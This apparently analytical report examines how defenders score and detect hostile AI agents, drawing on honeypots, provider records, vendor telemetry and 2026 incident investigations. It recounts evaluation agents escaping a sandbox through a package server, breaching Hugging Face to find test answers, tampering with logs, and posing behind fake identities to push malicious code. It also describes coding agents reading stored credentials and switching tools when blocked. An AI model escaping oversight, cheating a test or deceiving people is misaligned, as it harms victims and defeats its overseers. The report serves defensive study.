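A slow response is good evidence of a person if nearly all agents respond quickly. If only 30% do, a slow response is almost no evidence either way, though a quick one still clearly suggests an agent. A defender can therefore raise agent-likeness after a quick response, but shouldn't rule out an agent because of a slow one.

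A quick response helps identify an AI agent only when the visitor has just answered a question that requires language. Ordinary servers don't include such questions, so a quick response there is more likely to come from a script.

### A web honeypot with one suspicious visitor

The security researcher Mario Candela used Beelzebub, an open-source honeypot framework, to build a decoy website. According to a summary of his write-up on daily.dev, he put fake credentials in the page's source code comments and added hidden instructions for language models. Within hours, the site received 58 requests over 19 minutes from one exit node of Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from.

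Candela attributes the requests to an AI agent. The visitor picked the fake credentials out of the comments, changed strategy during the session, and switched between `curl`, Python and a client presenting itself as a web browser. The requests came in bursts, with a "sawtooth" timing pattern.

On average, the requests were 20 seconds apart, more than ten times Palisade's limit. But the average is misleading when requests come in bursts. *Honeyval* (2026), which tests web honeypots against hacking agents, describes agents that write a Python script to send a set of requests. The gaps within a burst then depend on the script, and only the gaps between bursts include the model's inference time.

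Suppose that 50 of the 57 gaps between requests lasted 0.2 seconds and the other seven lasted about 160 seconds each. The mean gap would be about 20 seconds, which is typical of a person, but the median would be 0.2 seconds, which is typical of a bot. A detector should therefore group the requests into bursts and check whether each burst depends on the results of the previous one.

The case is plausible, but it's only one session and nobody has confirmed what was behind it. Many people share a Tor exit node, so the tool changes could come from more than one visitor. A script can also claim to be a browser or search a page's comments for the word "password". The signs are more convincing together than individually, and the strategy change would be the hardest to explain with a simple script.

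Candela's fake credentials may stay useful for longer than hidden instructions. Developers can train a model to ignore such instructions, but an agent sent to steal credentials still has to look for them.

### Larger deployments in 2026

Symantec, a security vendor, ran a honeypot that imitated an unprotected AI service. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026), the honeypot had received over 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses by the time Symantec published its report in October.

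One attack agent that connected to the honeypot looks for exposed language models and runs on them at their owners' expense, a practice called LLMjacking. Because the agent's software has to send its instructions to whatever model it uses, Symantec obtained the full set. The instructions listed about 74 tools, for tasks such as scanning for targets and stealing databases, and allowed up to 100,000 steps without human approval. The model was also instructed to treat credential theft as ordinary development work.

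The recorded instructions are better evidence than response times or changes of tool because they show both that an agent was at work and that its purpose was hostile. Ordinary execution telemetry rarely shows either. However, the honeypot did not run the agent's tools, so Symantec learned what the operators wanted the agent to do but not how it behaves on a victim's machine.

The 127,000 figure counts requests rather than agents. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* notes that Symantec does not say how many attackers sent the requests or how many victims the agent compromised.

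Similar caution applies to other decoys that imitate AI services. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* (2026) reports almost 3,000 attempts, from just over 20 addresses, to steal keys from a proxy that connects companies to AI providers. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes attackers who sent prompts designed to make an agent run a system command. In both cases the targets were AI systems, but the attacker could have been a person or a simple script.

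The newest sightings come from the security company NebuSec, whose decoys make the attacking tool's machine open a connection back to NebuSec. According to @IT's *ARTEXを3分で陥落 AIハッカーを返り討ちにする“ハッカーほいほい”が有能過ぎた* (2026), a Japanese news report, the company put the decoys on its website on 15 November 2026. On 30 November it observed and verified five sessions, two from an AI penetration-testing tool called ARTEX and three from a framework it could not name. NebuSec had published its research two days earlier, so some of the visitors may have been curious readers trying out their tools.

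### What honeypots cannot measure

Honeypots don't show how common hostile agents are on real networks. Reworr and Volkov acknowledge that their honeypot covers only a narrow slice of the world's attack traffic. The type of decoy also determines who comes, since a server with weak passwords attracts bulk scanners and a fake model server attracts people looking for free computing. If next year's honeypots record more agents, it could be because researchers built more attractive decoys.

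A company needs to know its own base rate, the share of its sessions that come from attacking agents. A honeypot can't supply this because it records almost no benign sessions. Even a perfect count would give only the share of agents among attackers who target whatever they find on the internet.

Attackers who choose their targets carefully may never touch a public decoy. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets, an agent inferred that the company might hold the answers to a test it was taking. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* (2026) describes how it then broke into the company's systems. A fake SSH server elsewhere on the internet would not have recorded that choice. But on its way, the agent took over an unsecured public sandbox for running code, and a decoy sandbox might have caught it.

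Honeypots also miss attackers who use AI only for preparation, for instance to write malware that a person later installs. Some agents recognise decoys and leave, so honeypot records probably overrepresent careless attackers.

Bridges and colleagues describe a "data desert" in research on honeypots that use language models. Most studies rely on either large amounts of unsophisticated traffic or small tests with human users. These honeypots are best suited to skilled automated attackers, who hardly appear in the data.

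For risk scoring, honeypots are most useful for estimating how often hostile agents take a particular action, which is the $P(e\mid H)$ in the likelihood ratio. But the samples so far are tiny. Even if all three of Palisade's confirmed agents had listed the accounts on the machine, the true share of such agents that do so could be as low as 37%, at 95% confidence.

Attackers can also corrupt honeypot data. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite a case in which attackers fed the domain names of legitimate security companies into research honeypots, and other defenders then blocked those domains. A defender should therefore check indicators from a honeypot before adding them to a blocking rule.

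The other term in the likelihood ratio, $P(e\mid B)$, has to be measured on ordinary machines. A rule based on Candela's signs might identify every agent that visits a honeypot and still be useless on a build server, where a coding assistant may also work in bursts, switch from `curl` to Python after an error and read credentials from a configuration file. Honeypot data can't reveal these false alarms because no legitimate jobs run there. Legitimate jobs do run around decoys placed inside a working network, so defenders can measure how often legitimate software sets them off.

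## What model providers' records and incident investigations show

A company that runs a language model as a service can observe attackers who never enter a honeypot, because their prompts and the output of their commands pass through its servers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has analysed a year of such records. In 2026, several organisations also published investigations of attacks by agents, which make it possible to compare what the company running the agent noticed with what the target of the attack noticed.

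### Anthropic's score for banned accounts

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each account had done and matched the techniques to ATT&CK. This gave 13,873 observations, about 17 per account, covering all 14 tactics and 482 techniques.

They also gave each account an AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES) from 0 to 100, which is the sum of three components.

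| Component | Points | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | Clarity of intent, technical skill, threat intelligence about the user, attempts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | How far the model could help with the requested harm, and through which interface |
| Impact | 0–30 | Actual or potential harm, as judged by safety classifiers and investigators |

Claude grades the user's technical skill from their prompts and tool use. Coding agents and programmatic access get more points than a chat window because they can automate actions.

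Risk formulas in security traditionally multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so the result is zero if any of them is zero. That makes sense for estimating whether an attack will succeed. But Anthropic wanted to know which accounts deserve attention, and Guru and colleagues give two cases that multiplying the factors would hide and adding them would show. In one, an inexperienced user with no bad intent accidentally produces a working exploit that can spread by itself. In the other, a user with clear malicious intent has built malware that has no known victim yet.

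The score's designers acknowledge that it does not predict whether an attack will succeed. Because the score adds three components, a high value in one can also make up for a low value in another. Suppose one account has 30 points for threat, 30 for vulnerability and none for impact, while another has 20 for each. Both total 60. If the components were instead each scaled from 0 to 1 and multiplied together, the first account would get 0 and the second about 0.22. The three components are worth keeping next to the total, because an investigator choosing between cases would want to know whether an attack is still in preparation or may already have a victim.

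The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33.5% in the first half of the study to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues think attackers are using AI for riskier work, but say better detection may explain part of the increase.

### Which features go with a high score

The number of techniques an account used correlated only weakly with its risk score (0.27), explaining about 7% of the variation in scores in a linear fit. The median account used 16 techniques, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30. Technical skill correlated about as weakly with the rest of the score (0.28).

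Scores did not clearly differ by interface either, which is surprising because the interface counts toward the score. Accounts that used only the chat window presumably gained as many points from other factors.

Every account in the study was banned, so the weak correlation only compares more dangerous attackers with less dangerous ones. Rules that add up distinct tactics, such as Splunk's default alert, have to separate attackers from ordinary users, and a count could still do that well even if it ranked attackers badly. Studying only banned accounts may also have weakened the correlation, since it leaves out all the accounts with no malicious techniques and no risk.

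The best single indicator was lateral movement (moving between machines inside a network). The 54 accounts that used Claude for it had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Remote logins, the use of valid accounts, credential dumping and web shells (scripts that let an attacker run commands on a web server) were three to five times as common among the highest-risk accounts as among all accounts.

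These techniques take place on the victim's machines and can appear in execution telemetry, but most of the activity in the study would not. For example, 69% of the accounts used Claude to develop tools, mostly malware, and a victim has no record of someone writing malware on another computer. More than half of the accounts also sought help disabling or bypassing security software, which could remove telemetry from the victim's machines.

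The finding about lateral movement is partly circular because Anthropic designed the score it is based on. Guru and colleagues say that lateral movement, credential dumping and web shells carry the highest risk weight per account. If the score adds points for requesting these techniques, accounts that request them will score higher whether or not they do more harm.

Guru and colleagues checked for circularity in technical skill by removing it from the score, and the ranking of accounts hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.96). That check does not cover lateral movement. Researchers could do a similar check by removing any points an account receives for lateral movement and seeing whether the ten-point gap remains. It would be better still to compare the techniques with an outcome that Anthropic doesn't score, such as the number of confirmed victims.

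The circularity could get worse. Anthropic is expanding its classifiers to catch techniques associated with high scores, and its safety classifiers also help set the impact component of the score. A later study could therefore find a stronger link between these techniques and high scores only because the classifiers had been expanded to catch them.

The selection of accounts also limits the findings. Guru and colleagues chose accounts with enough detail to map onto ATT&CK, so they were less likely to include an attacker who made a few harmless-looking requests. They could not include attackers whom Anthropic never caught.

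Most importantly for risk scoring, the study includes no legitimate accounts. Its finding that 6.5% of the banned accounts used Claude for lateral movement gives a rough $P(e\mid H)$, but a likelihood ratio also needs $P(e\mid B)$, which the study does not provide. Professional penetration testers ask for help with lateral movement too, and Anthropic runs a verification programme so that they can continue. The 6.5% is also based on requests to a model, which may not match what attackers did on their victims' networks.

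### The GTG-1002 campaign

One campaign, GTG-1002, received the maximum score of 100. Mittelsteadt and colleagues report that Anthropic detected it in September 2025 and attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group tried to break into about 30 organisations, and AI agents did 80% to 90% of the work.

The group used 30 techniques across 13 tactics, a number Guru and colleagues say is comparable to dozens of medium-risk accounts. They attribute the high score to how the group organised its agent. The group ran Claude Code on a machine set up for security testing and connected it to ordinary testing tools. The agent ran commands, decided what to probe next and adapted to unfamiliar systems. People set the strategy and directed the final download of data.

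The score is weak evidence for this explanation. As Guru and colleagues describe the three components, none adds points specifically for orchestration. The group also had clear intent and had compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries, both of which would raise the score even if people had run the entire campaign. The description of what the agent did is better evidence that this campaign was unusual.

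Anthropic and any single victim would have had very different records of the operation. Anthropic could observe the instructions and tool calls, and could see that the operation was working on many targets at once. A victim's telemetry could include scans of its public services, logins with stolen keys, queries to internal databases and large archives of documents prepared for removal. A risk score can add points for each of these, but none of them would show that a model had chosen the next step.

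Guru and colleagues note that ATT&CK has no entries for an agent linking the stages of an attack or deciding by itself where to go next. A list of ATT&CK labels therefore omits the feature they consider most important. A provenance graph would at least preserve the links between the steps.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the best-documented case because both OpenAI, which ran the agents, and Hugging Face published their findings. OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must exploit a software flaw. The agents worked in sandboxes without direct internet access but could fetch software from an internal package server. OpenAI's technical report describes how the agents turned that server into a message board and a route to the internet, then broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. An internal research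 model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

OpenAI had several chances to notice:

- **Late May.** An internal team observed an agent using the message board and instances of forbidden internet access.
- **27 June.** A monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program checks many machines for open services. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the package server as a message board and a route to other systems. On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.
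- **5 July.** After the package server had failed under heavy use, responders found an unauthorised user account and plug-ins that could run commands. They took the server offline and rebuilt it, and cyber evaluations resumed two days later.
- **19 July.** The monitoring tool flagged unusual identity-related calls linked to the package server. OpenAI investigated, began stopping the evaluations and found the connection to Hugging Face the next day.

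The June alert was correct, but people then judged it unimportant, possibly because a port sweep is normal during a hacking test and its likelihood ratio would therefore be close to 1. It would have been better to ask whether the agents had permission to use the package server this way, because the answer does not depend on how common hacking is in the test.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI says more mildly that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The record supports Axios' conclusion at least for 27 June, when responders had already found the message board. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders responsible for the July response did not know about the board or understand what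 the communication between agents meant.

A risk score could have passed some of that information from one team to the other, but only if it was attached to the right entity. Greenblatt (2026) counts about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes between 7 and 13 July. A score for the package server would have combined the evidence that separate sandbox scores would have split up. If points had a half-life of seven days, about 45% of those from the June alert would have remained on 5 July, when responders found the unauthorised account.

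### What Hugging Face noticed

Agents first obtained secrets from one of Hugging Face's production machines early on Saturday 11 July and ran their first command there that afternoon. OpenAI reports that the agents went from running code in one place to having administrator-level access in several clusters in under 13 hours.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, says that the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week". Its software looks for anomalies in security telemetry and uses a language model to sort them. Hugging Face credits the detection to the correlation between several signals rather than to any single event. Combining signals in this way is the purpose of a risk score. The disclosure shows that the method can find a real attack, but it does not include the weights or the number of false alarms, so readers cannot tell how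 much work the method creates on ordinary days.

Hugging Face also changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The change suggests that the weekend may have delayed its response.

The agents left traces that could mislead a detector designed to recognize agents. OpenAI found that they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing machines. A script they installed collected new commands every five seconds. Agents had written the script and were choosing the commands it ran, but the regular interval looks like conventional scripted activity. The script collected its commands from a public dataset on Hugging Face's own platform, so the destination would not have looked foreign.

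Failures were a more useful sign of an autonomous attacker. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. Some were dry runs, which ask a service to simulate an action without carrying it out. Hugging Face said that agents let an attacker test more paths and replace failed ones faster. That fits the laboratory evidence on how agents respond to errors. However, legitimate agents can also fail often, and administrators use dry runs to avoid mistakes.

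Elastic, which sells detection software, argues that its existing behaviour rules look for the kinds of activity that occurred at each stage. This is plausible, since the agents still had to obtain credentials and move between machines. However, the claim does not cover how many false alarms the rules would raise.

On 16 July, five days before OpenAI publicly disclosed its role, Hugging Face concluded that an autonomous agent system had run the whole attack. It got this right without access to the prompts. It could not tell which model was responsible, although it thought the harness resembled one made for security research. This is good evidence that a victim can recognise an agent from thousands of actions, but it gives little indication of whether four commands on a server would be enough. Hugging Face also had an unusually detailed record. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging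 Face* (Schneier, 2026) relays that it rebuilt the timeline partly from logs on a sandbox the agent had used.

### How the two investigations met

OpenAI and Hugging Face investigated the same attack for several days without knowing it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had left in an outside storage account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. It had also found the same storage account and the hostname of OpenAI's package server. These matches connected the two cases without either company having to recognise the other's agent by its timing or style.

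Much of this account depends on OpenAI's description of its own conduct. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) provides an outside check. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices. However, OpenAI limited the period they investigated to 7 to 13 July, which leaves out the alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July. Their work is therefore better evidence of what the agents did than of how well OpenAI responded.

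They found that agents had tried to tamper with logs. An agent that can alter telemetry can lower any risk score computed from it. OpenAI says that it observed attempts to manipulate records of tool use, but that none affected the logs its monitors ultimately read.

OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have caught the early activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The reasoning contains evidence that ordinary telemetry lacks. For example, one agent wrote that it was attacking Hugging Face with a leaked token and that this was "potentially outside intended scope". But OpenAI made the claim after studying the incident and gives no false-alarm rate.

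### The UK test runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a similar incident later that month. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which agents tried to solve a challenge on a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity.

Agents acted against real people or organisations in ten of the runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

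The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor. Staff opened the agent's records within minutes and found the malicious code proposal. They ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

The activity was detected because Tor use was unusual on that network. Many developers use GitHub every day, so network telemetry alone would give little reason for alarm when an agent creates an account or posts a comment there. If the agent had not used Tor to get around GitHub's restrictions, this alert would not have happened. AISI acknowledges that its general monitoring caught the activity after the fact and that it had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation in real time.

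The maintainer had even less evidence, only the proposed code and the accounts promoting it. The maintainer could reject the code on that basis without establishing whether an agent had written it. The maintainer's record was also unreliable, because the agent, after being challenged, edited its earlier public activity to look harmless.

Ten runs out of 122 is about 8%, but this is not a reliable base rate for a company's own agents. AISI's agents were solving a hacking challenge with their filters off, and mistakes in some prompts led agents to treat it as unsolvable within the rules. The runs were also not independent, because later agents found and reused accounts an earlier one left behind.

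The table compares how long detection took in the two July incidents. For OpenAI, the time is measured from when the agents regained internet access after the package server was rebuilt. Measured from their first access in May, it would be almost eight weeks.

| Who detected it | Start of the activity | Alert or detection | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 July | 19 July | 11 days |
| Hugging Face | 11 July | Week of 13 July | About 2 to 5 days |
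| AISI | 25 July | 28 July | About 3 days |

All three delays are much longer than the 13 hours in which the agents spread through Hugging Face. AISI responded quickly after the alert, so most of its delay came before anyone knew there was something to investigate.

### The provider's view and the victim's view

A model provider and a victim hold different parts of the evidence. The table assumes that the attacker runs the harness and uses a model hosted by the provider.

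| Evidence | Model provider | Victim |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and replies | Yes | Rarely |
| Preparation, such as writing malware | If the attacker uses the model for it | No |
| Commands | Those the model proposes | Those that reach the victim's systems, whoever chose them |
| Effects | What the tools report back to the model | Changes to files, accounts and machines |
| Other targets | Those attacked through the same account | No |
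| Whether the activity was authorised | What the user claims | The victim's own policies and records |

The provider has better evidence that an agent is acting, because it runs the model. It often has better evidence of intent too, but the words in a prompt can mislead. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, it had to submit many real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. Hugging Face said the filters could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. It instead ran the analysis on its own machines with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and finished in hours what would usually take days.

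The victim knows whom it has authorised to work on its systems, so it does not have to rely on a user's claim to be authorised. It can also respond to stolen credentials or changed files without working out what the attacker intended. But it has to find those effects among all the other activity on its network.

Unusually, OpenAI could observe both the model and the network where the trouble started, because it ran both. It still did not stop the activity until July, partly because it had focused its monitoring of models' reasoning on internal coding work and paid less attention to research runs.

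### When an attack uses several providers

A model provider can see the most of an attack when the attacker does everything through its service. Mittelsteadt and colleagues argue that this is why Anthropic could observe so much of the GTG-1002 campaign. They expect later attackers to divide the work among several providers, so that each receives requests that may look harmless on their own.

Splitting an attack across providers can hide much of the evidence from each one. Suppose one account in 10,000 is hostile, and an attack involves six independent requests that are each eight times as common from hostile accounts as from benign ones. A provider that receives all six can multiply the likelihood ratios to get $8^6$, or 262,144, which puts the probability that the account is hostile at about 96%. If the attacker sends two requests to each of three providers, each provider has a ratio of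 only $8^2=64$, and the probability is about 0.6%. None of the three has a good reason to ban the account, although their combined evidence is the same as before.

The real loss may be larger, because a request can look less suspicious without the one that follows it. For example, a request to sort a list of account names looks like ordinary office work if the next request, to try a stolen password on each account, is missing.

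Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite an experiment that combined Llama 70B and Claude 3 Opus to generate malicious code. Together the models succeeded in 43% of cases, compared with 3% in isolation. The experiment used older models and measured whether the attackers got their code, not whether a provider would have noticed them. Real attacks have also combined models, including a campaign against the Mexican government that used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

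An attacker who runs an open-weight model on private hardware leaves no record with any model provider. If an attacker instead takes over a victim's agent, a provider has a record, but it is under a legitimate customer's account.

Dividing the work between models doesn't reduce the evidence on the victim's network the way it reduces the evidence in each provider's records. Whichever model suggested each command, the attacker still has to use stolen credentials and reach the data on that network. The victim therefore needs a risk score that works without help from a provider.

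When providers have records, the Hugging Face case suggests they should start by comparing stolen credentials, hostnames and storage accounts with victims' records. These details were enough to connect two investigations, and they are much less sensitive than customers' prompts. Mittelsteadt and colleagues also propose verifiable identifiers for agents, but a stolen credential can link two records even when the agent has no identifier.

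## How legitimate AI agents and automated jobs trigger attack detections

Honeypots and records of banned accounts do not show how often harmless activity matches a detection rule. In 2026, several security vendors published evidence on this from ordinary customers' machines, where AI agents had triggered the vendors' rules.

### A week of Sophos telemetry

Sophos examined seven days of Windows telemetry from June 2026 and counted the rules that fired on processes descended from an AI agent. Some are blocking rules, which stop the action. Others are silent rules, which let the action continue but record it so that the software can group it with other events. Splunk's password-file rule similarly adds points to a host without raising an alert.

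| Category | Share of blocking hits | Share of silent hits |
|---|---|---|
| Credential access | 56.2% | Under 10% |
| Execution | 28.8% | 11.1% |
| Evasion | At most 4.1% | 38.5% |
| Command and control | At most 4.1% | 34.0% |

The two columns differ partly because vendors can block only what harmless software rarely does. Agents constantly start child processes and open network connections. These actions can resemble evasion or contact with an attacker's server, but a product that blocked them all would be unusable. Few ordinary programs decrypt another program's saved passwords, so a rule can block that. A blocking rule that fires on a harmless agent creates a false alarm and also interrupts someone's work.

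Sophos counted unique machines, so an agent that retries an action a hundred times does not inflate the figures. However, the percentages are shares of the hits, so they do not mean that 56.2% of agents touched credentials.

Sophos does not say how many machines the figures cover. The rounded percentages would fit a total as low as 73 for the blocking rules, with 41 for credential access and 21 for execution. They would also fit much larger totals, but readers can't rule out a small sample. The Hacker News calls the data a limited view of one vendor's customers, "not an industry census".

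The third-largest blocking category, "Disrupt" (4.1%), contains programs that agents tried to run and that had a low reputation in Sophos' records. None of those Sophos examined appeared malicious. This kind of false alarm is hard to avoid with coding agents, because a program that an agent has just written and compiled has no reputation yet.

### Browser passwords, saved credentials and startup scripts

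The rule that produced the most credential-access hits, 42.6% of the total, fires when a process decrypts a browser's stored credentials through the Data Protection API, the Windows service that encrypts them for each user. Password-stealing malware does this, but so does GStack, a popular pack of add-on skills for coding agents. Sophos recorded GStack's `/browse` skill, which lets an agent control a web browser, running under Claude Code and using PowerShell to decrypt browser data. Sophos considers the activity almost certainly benign but still thinks the rule was right to fire.

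In another case, Claude Code closed the browser's processes and ran a Python script that read the browser's credential store. It also ran `cmdkey /list`, which lists the credentials saved in Windows Credential Manager. Sophos says this would be enough to get one of its analysts on a call. The agent was running with `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, which lets it act without asking the user first, so the user may not have known about these commands.

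A third agent, in the code editor Cursor, used PowerShell to try to write a script into the Windows startup folder, where it would run at every login. Attackers do this to keep their access after a restart, and a Sophos rule blocked the attempt. The script's filename suggested a link to an application called EZConvert, but Sophos did not have the script's contents and could not confirm its purpose, so the alert remains unexplained and cannot be counted as a proven false alarm.

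### An agent that changes tools when blocked

The fourth case began when OpenAI's Codex tried to install Python from the official website. It used `certutil`, a Windows certificate management tool that can also download files and that attackers often use to fetch malware.

| Time | What Codex tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47:35 | Download with `certutil` | Blocked |
| 06:47:36 | The same download to a different path | Blocked |
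| 06:57:44 | Several more `certutil` variations | Blocked |
| 06:57:47 | Download with `bitsadmin`, a file-transfer tool | Blocked by another rule |

Codex changed its method for a harmless reason, but such a change used to distinguish a live attacker from a script. A script would normally have stopped or repeated the same command.

Changing method after a block is weaker evidence of an attack when coding agents do it too. Suppose, using invented but plausible numbers, that 60% of intruders change method after a block but only 0.1% of benign sessions do. The likelihood ratio is 600, which adds 9.2 to the base-2 log-odds of an attack. If coding agents then make up 5% of the benign sessions that meet a block, and half of them change method, the benign share rises to about 2.6%. The ratio falls to 23 and adds only 4.5. The ratio would be even lower on a developer's laptop, where agents may account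 for most of the blocked sessions.

The change of tool also weakens the usual practice of counting distinct tactics so that repeated events don't inflate the score. The two rules that stopped Codex, `Lateral_1b` and `Exec_5a`, are named after lateral movement and execution, so this one download could count as two tactics. Each new block also gives the agent a reason to try something that matches another rule. The web address stayed the same throughout, and an analyst would learn more about the agent's purpose by checking it than by counting the rules the agent had triggered.

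### A session that stayed ambiguous

Elastic investigated a longer chain of events on a developer's Mac on 23 July 2026. Shells started by Claude Code did the following:

- They polled a login page at a public tunnel address until it responded, then sent a username and password and downloaded a summary of spending.
- They opened a Cloudflare tunnel, which makes a program on the laptop reachable from the internet without opening a port in the firewall.
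- They installed LaunchAgents, which are macOS settings that start programs automatically, to keep the tunnels running. One of them checked the connection every 60 seconds.

An intruder could have done all this to keep control of the machine, or a developer to reach a private dashboard from elsewhere. Elastic did not determine which explanation was right. Linking the events in a provenance graph would help little, because the events are in fact related and an analyst would still need to know whether the developer had asked for a public tunnel.

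Elastic also has a counterpart to silent rules, called building blocks. One records every process an AI tool starts, even a routine `git status`. On this machine it also recorded Claude Code printing its own login token from the Mac's password store, which the product is documented to do.

### Intezer's count of noise

The largest published count comes from Intezer, a company that sorts security alerts for its customers. In *When the Whole Company Adopts AI*, Fishbein (2026) reviewed about 16.9 million alerts from many companies, found that about 73,000 (0.43%) were related to AI, and sorted those into three classes.

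| Class | Definition | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Legitimate activity that triggered a detection written before AI agents existed | 94.1% | 68,700 |
| Security risk | A genuine exposure without a compromise | 5.8% | 4,200 |
| Real attack | A confirmed compromise | 0.02% | 15 |

Besides agents, "AI-related" covers employees who gave ChatGPT access to company accounts and phishing emails that used the names of AI companies. Most of the real attacks Fishbein describes were such emails, and none was a compromise caused by a company's own agent, so the 0.02% does not estimate how often agents turn hostile. It is also unclear how a phishing email meets the definition of a confirmed compromise.

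Some of the noise is easy to recognise once an analyst reads the command. In one case, a Codex script triggered an alert for a possible reverse shell (a connection that gives an outsider control of a machine) when it looked for a free port on its own computer and started a Python program there. One rule at one customer produced 55% of all alerts with a "critical" verdict. It flagged `Expand.exe`, a Windows tool for unpacking files, while a coding agent was setting up a shell environment.

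The activity behind the alerts in the risk class also involved no attacker, but it could still cause harm. One agent wrote every secret in the Mac's password store to a temporary file to get the single access token it needed. Another used the tunnelling service ngrok to open a connection from the public internet to the user's machine. A score that measures only hostility should stay low in both cases, though the company would still want to know about them.

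For most of the noisiest detection rules, between 77% and 99% of the AI-related alerts were benign. The exception was a rule for ClickFix, a trick in which a web page persuades someone to paste and run a harmful command. Only 37% of its AI-related alerts were benign, which Fishbein attributes to coding agents that ran with their permission prompts switched off, a practice she counts as a risk. Most of the rule's AI-related alerts therefore came from unsafe use of agents rather than from ClickFix.

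AI-related alerts grew by 685%, or nearly eightfold, between February and June 2026. Fishbein applies this figure to the share of alerts in one place and to their volume in another, but the two can grow equally only if the total number of alerts stays constant. Intezer also took on new customers during the study, which would raise the volume even if each company's use of agents stayed the same. She also writes that alerts grew 18-fold in six months, without giving the dates. The upward trend is credible because Sophos saw the same change in its own rules, but the exact rate is not a good basis for a forecast.

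### An expensive agent with no attacker

Activity can be abnormal and harmful without being an attack. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* describes a case from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. An accounting agent entered a loop and made more than 15,000 API calls (requests to another program or service) in less than an hour. The calls cost about $50,000 and disrupted business transactions.

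*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) describes a loop that began when a formatting tool failed on a corrupted record and the agent kept trying to correct it. The post, from a small company's blog, attributes this account to Mandiant's report.

More than four calls a second would stand out against almost any baseline, and an alert would have been useful because someone needed to stop the agent. But the volume alone would not have shown whether the cause was a fault or a theft. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes criminals who used stolen keys to make over 500,000 calls to AI models in less than eight hours, at a cost of nearly $1 million. They made calls about four times as fast as the accounting agent, at roughly $2 a call instead of $3. A defender could not reliably tell the two cases apart by speed or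 price, and would get better evidence from where the calls came from and whether the owner had authorised them.

A volume threshold can also flag the accounting agent and miss the thief. Another group tested stolen keys with requests too small to trigger the victim's alerts.

In March, Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) recommended two other signals: a sudden spike in the ratio of input to output tokens, and illogical sequences of tool calls, such as a database query followed immediately by a call to an outside service. The second signal would need adjusting for each agent, because an accounting agent might query a database and then contact a bank as part of its normal work.

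### How older automation differs

Backups, scanners and similar jobs caused false alarms long before AI agents existed. Neither Sophos nor Fishbein counts them separately, so the comparison below is based on how such jobs usually work.

| Automation | What can look like an attack | What usually stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Backup | Reads almost every file, including password databases, and sends large amounts of data to another machine | Account, program, destination and schedule |
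| Vulnerability scanner | Sweeps ports, tries default passwords and tests for exploitable flaws | Source address, scan times and most of the checks |
| Software build | Downloads packages, runs shell commands, and creates and starts new programs | Build account, job template and package sources |
| Configuration management | Logs in to many machines as an administrator, installs software and changes services or scheduled tasks | Control server, account and tool |
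| Coding agent | Can do any of the above, and changes method after a failure | Harness and developer's account |

A backup may look more like data theft than most agent sessions do, but it does the same thing every night. Suppose it has read `/etc/shadow` on each of the last 30 nights. Adding one to the count and two to the total, as before, gives another read a probability of 31/32 and a rarity of about 0.05, so the event adds almost nothing to the score. If a coding agent runs a credential command that did not appear in its last 30 sessions, the probability is 1/32 and the rarity is 5, the same as for an intruder using that command for the first time.

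The defender could describe the agent's behaviour more broadly. If the agent touched some kind of credential store in 20 of the 30 sessions, "touches a credential store" has a rarity of only about 0.6. That removes most of the false alarm, but it would also remove most of the real alarm if an intruder took over the agent and stole every password on the machine. The defender doesn't face this choice with the backup, because its behaviour can be described narrowly.

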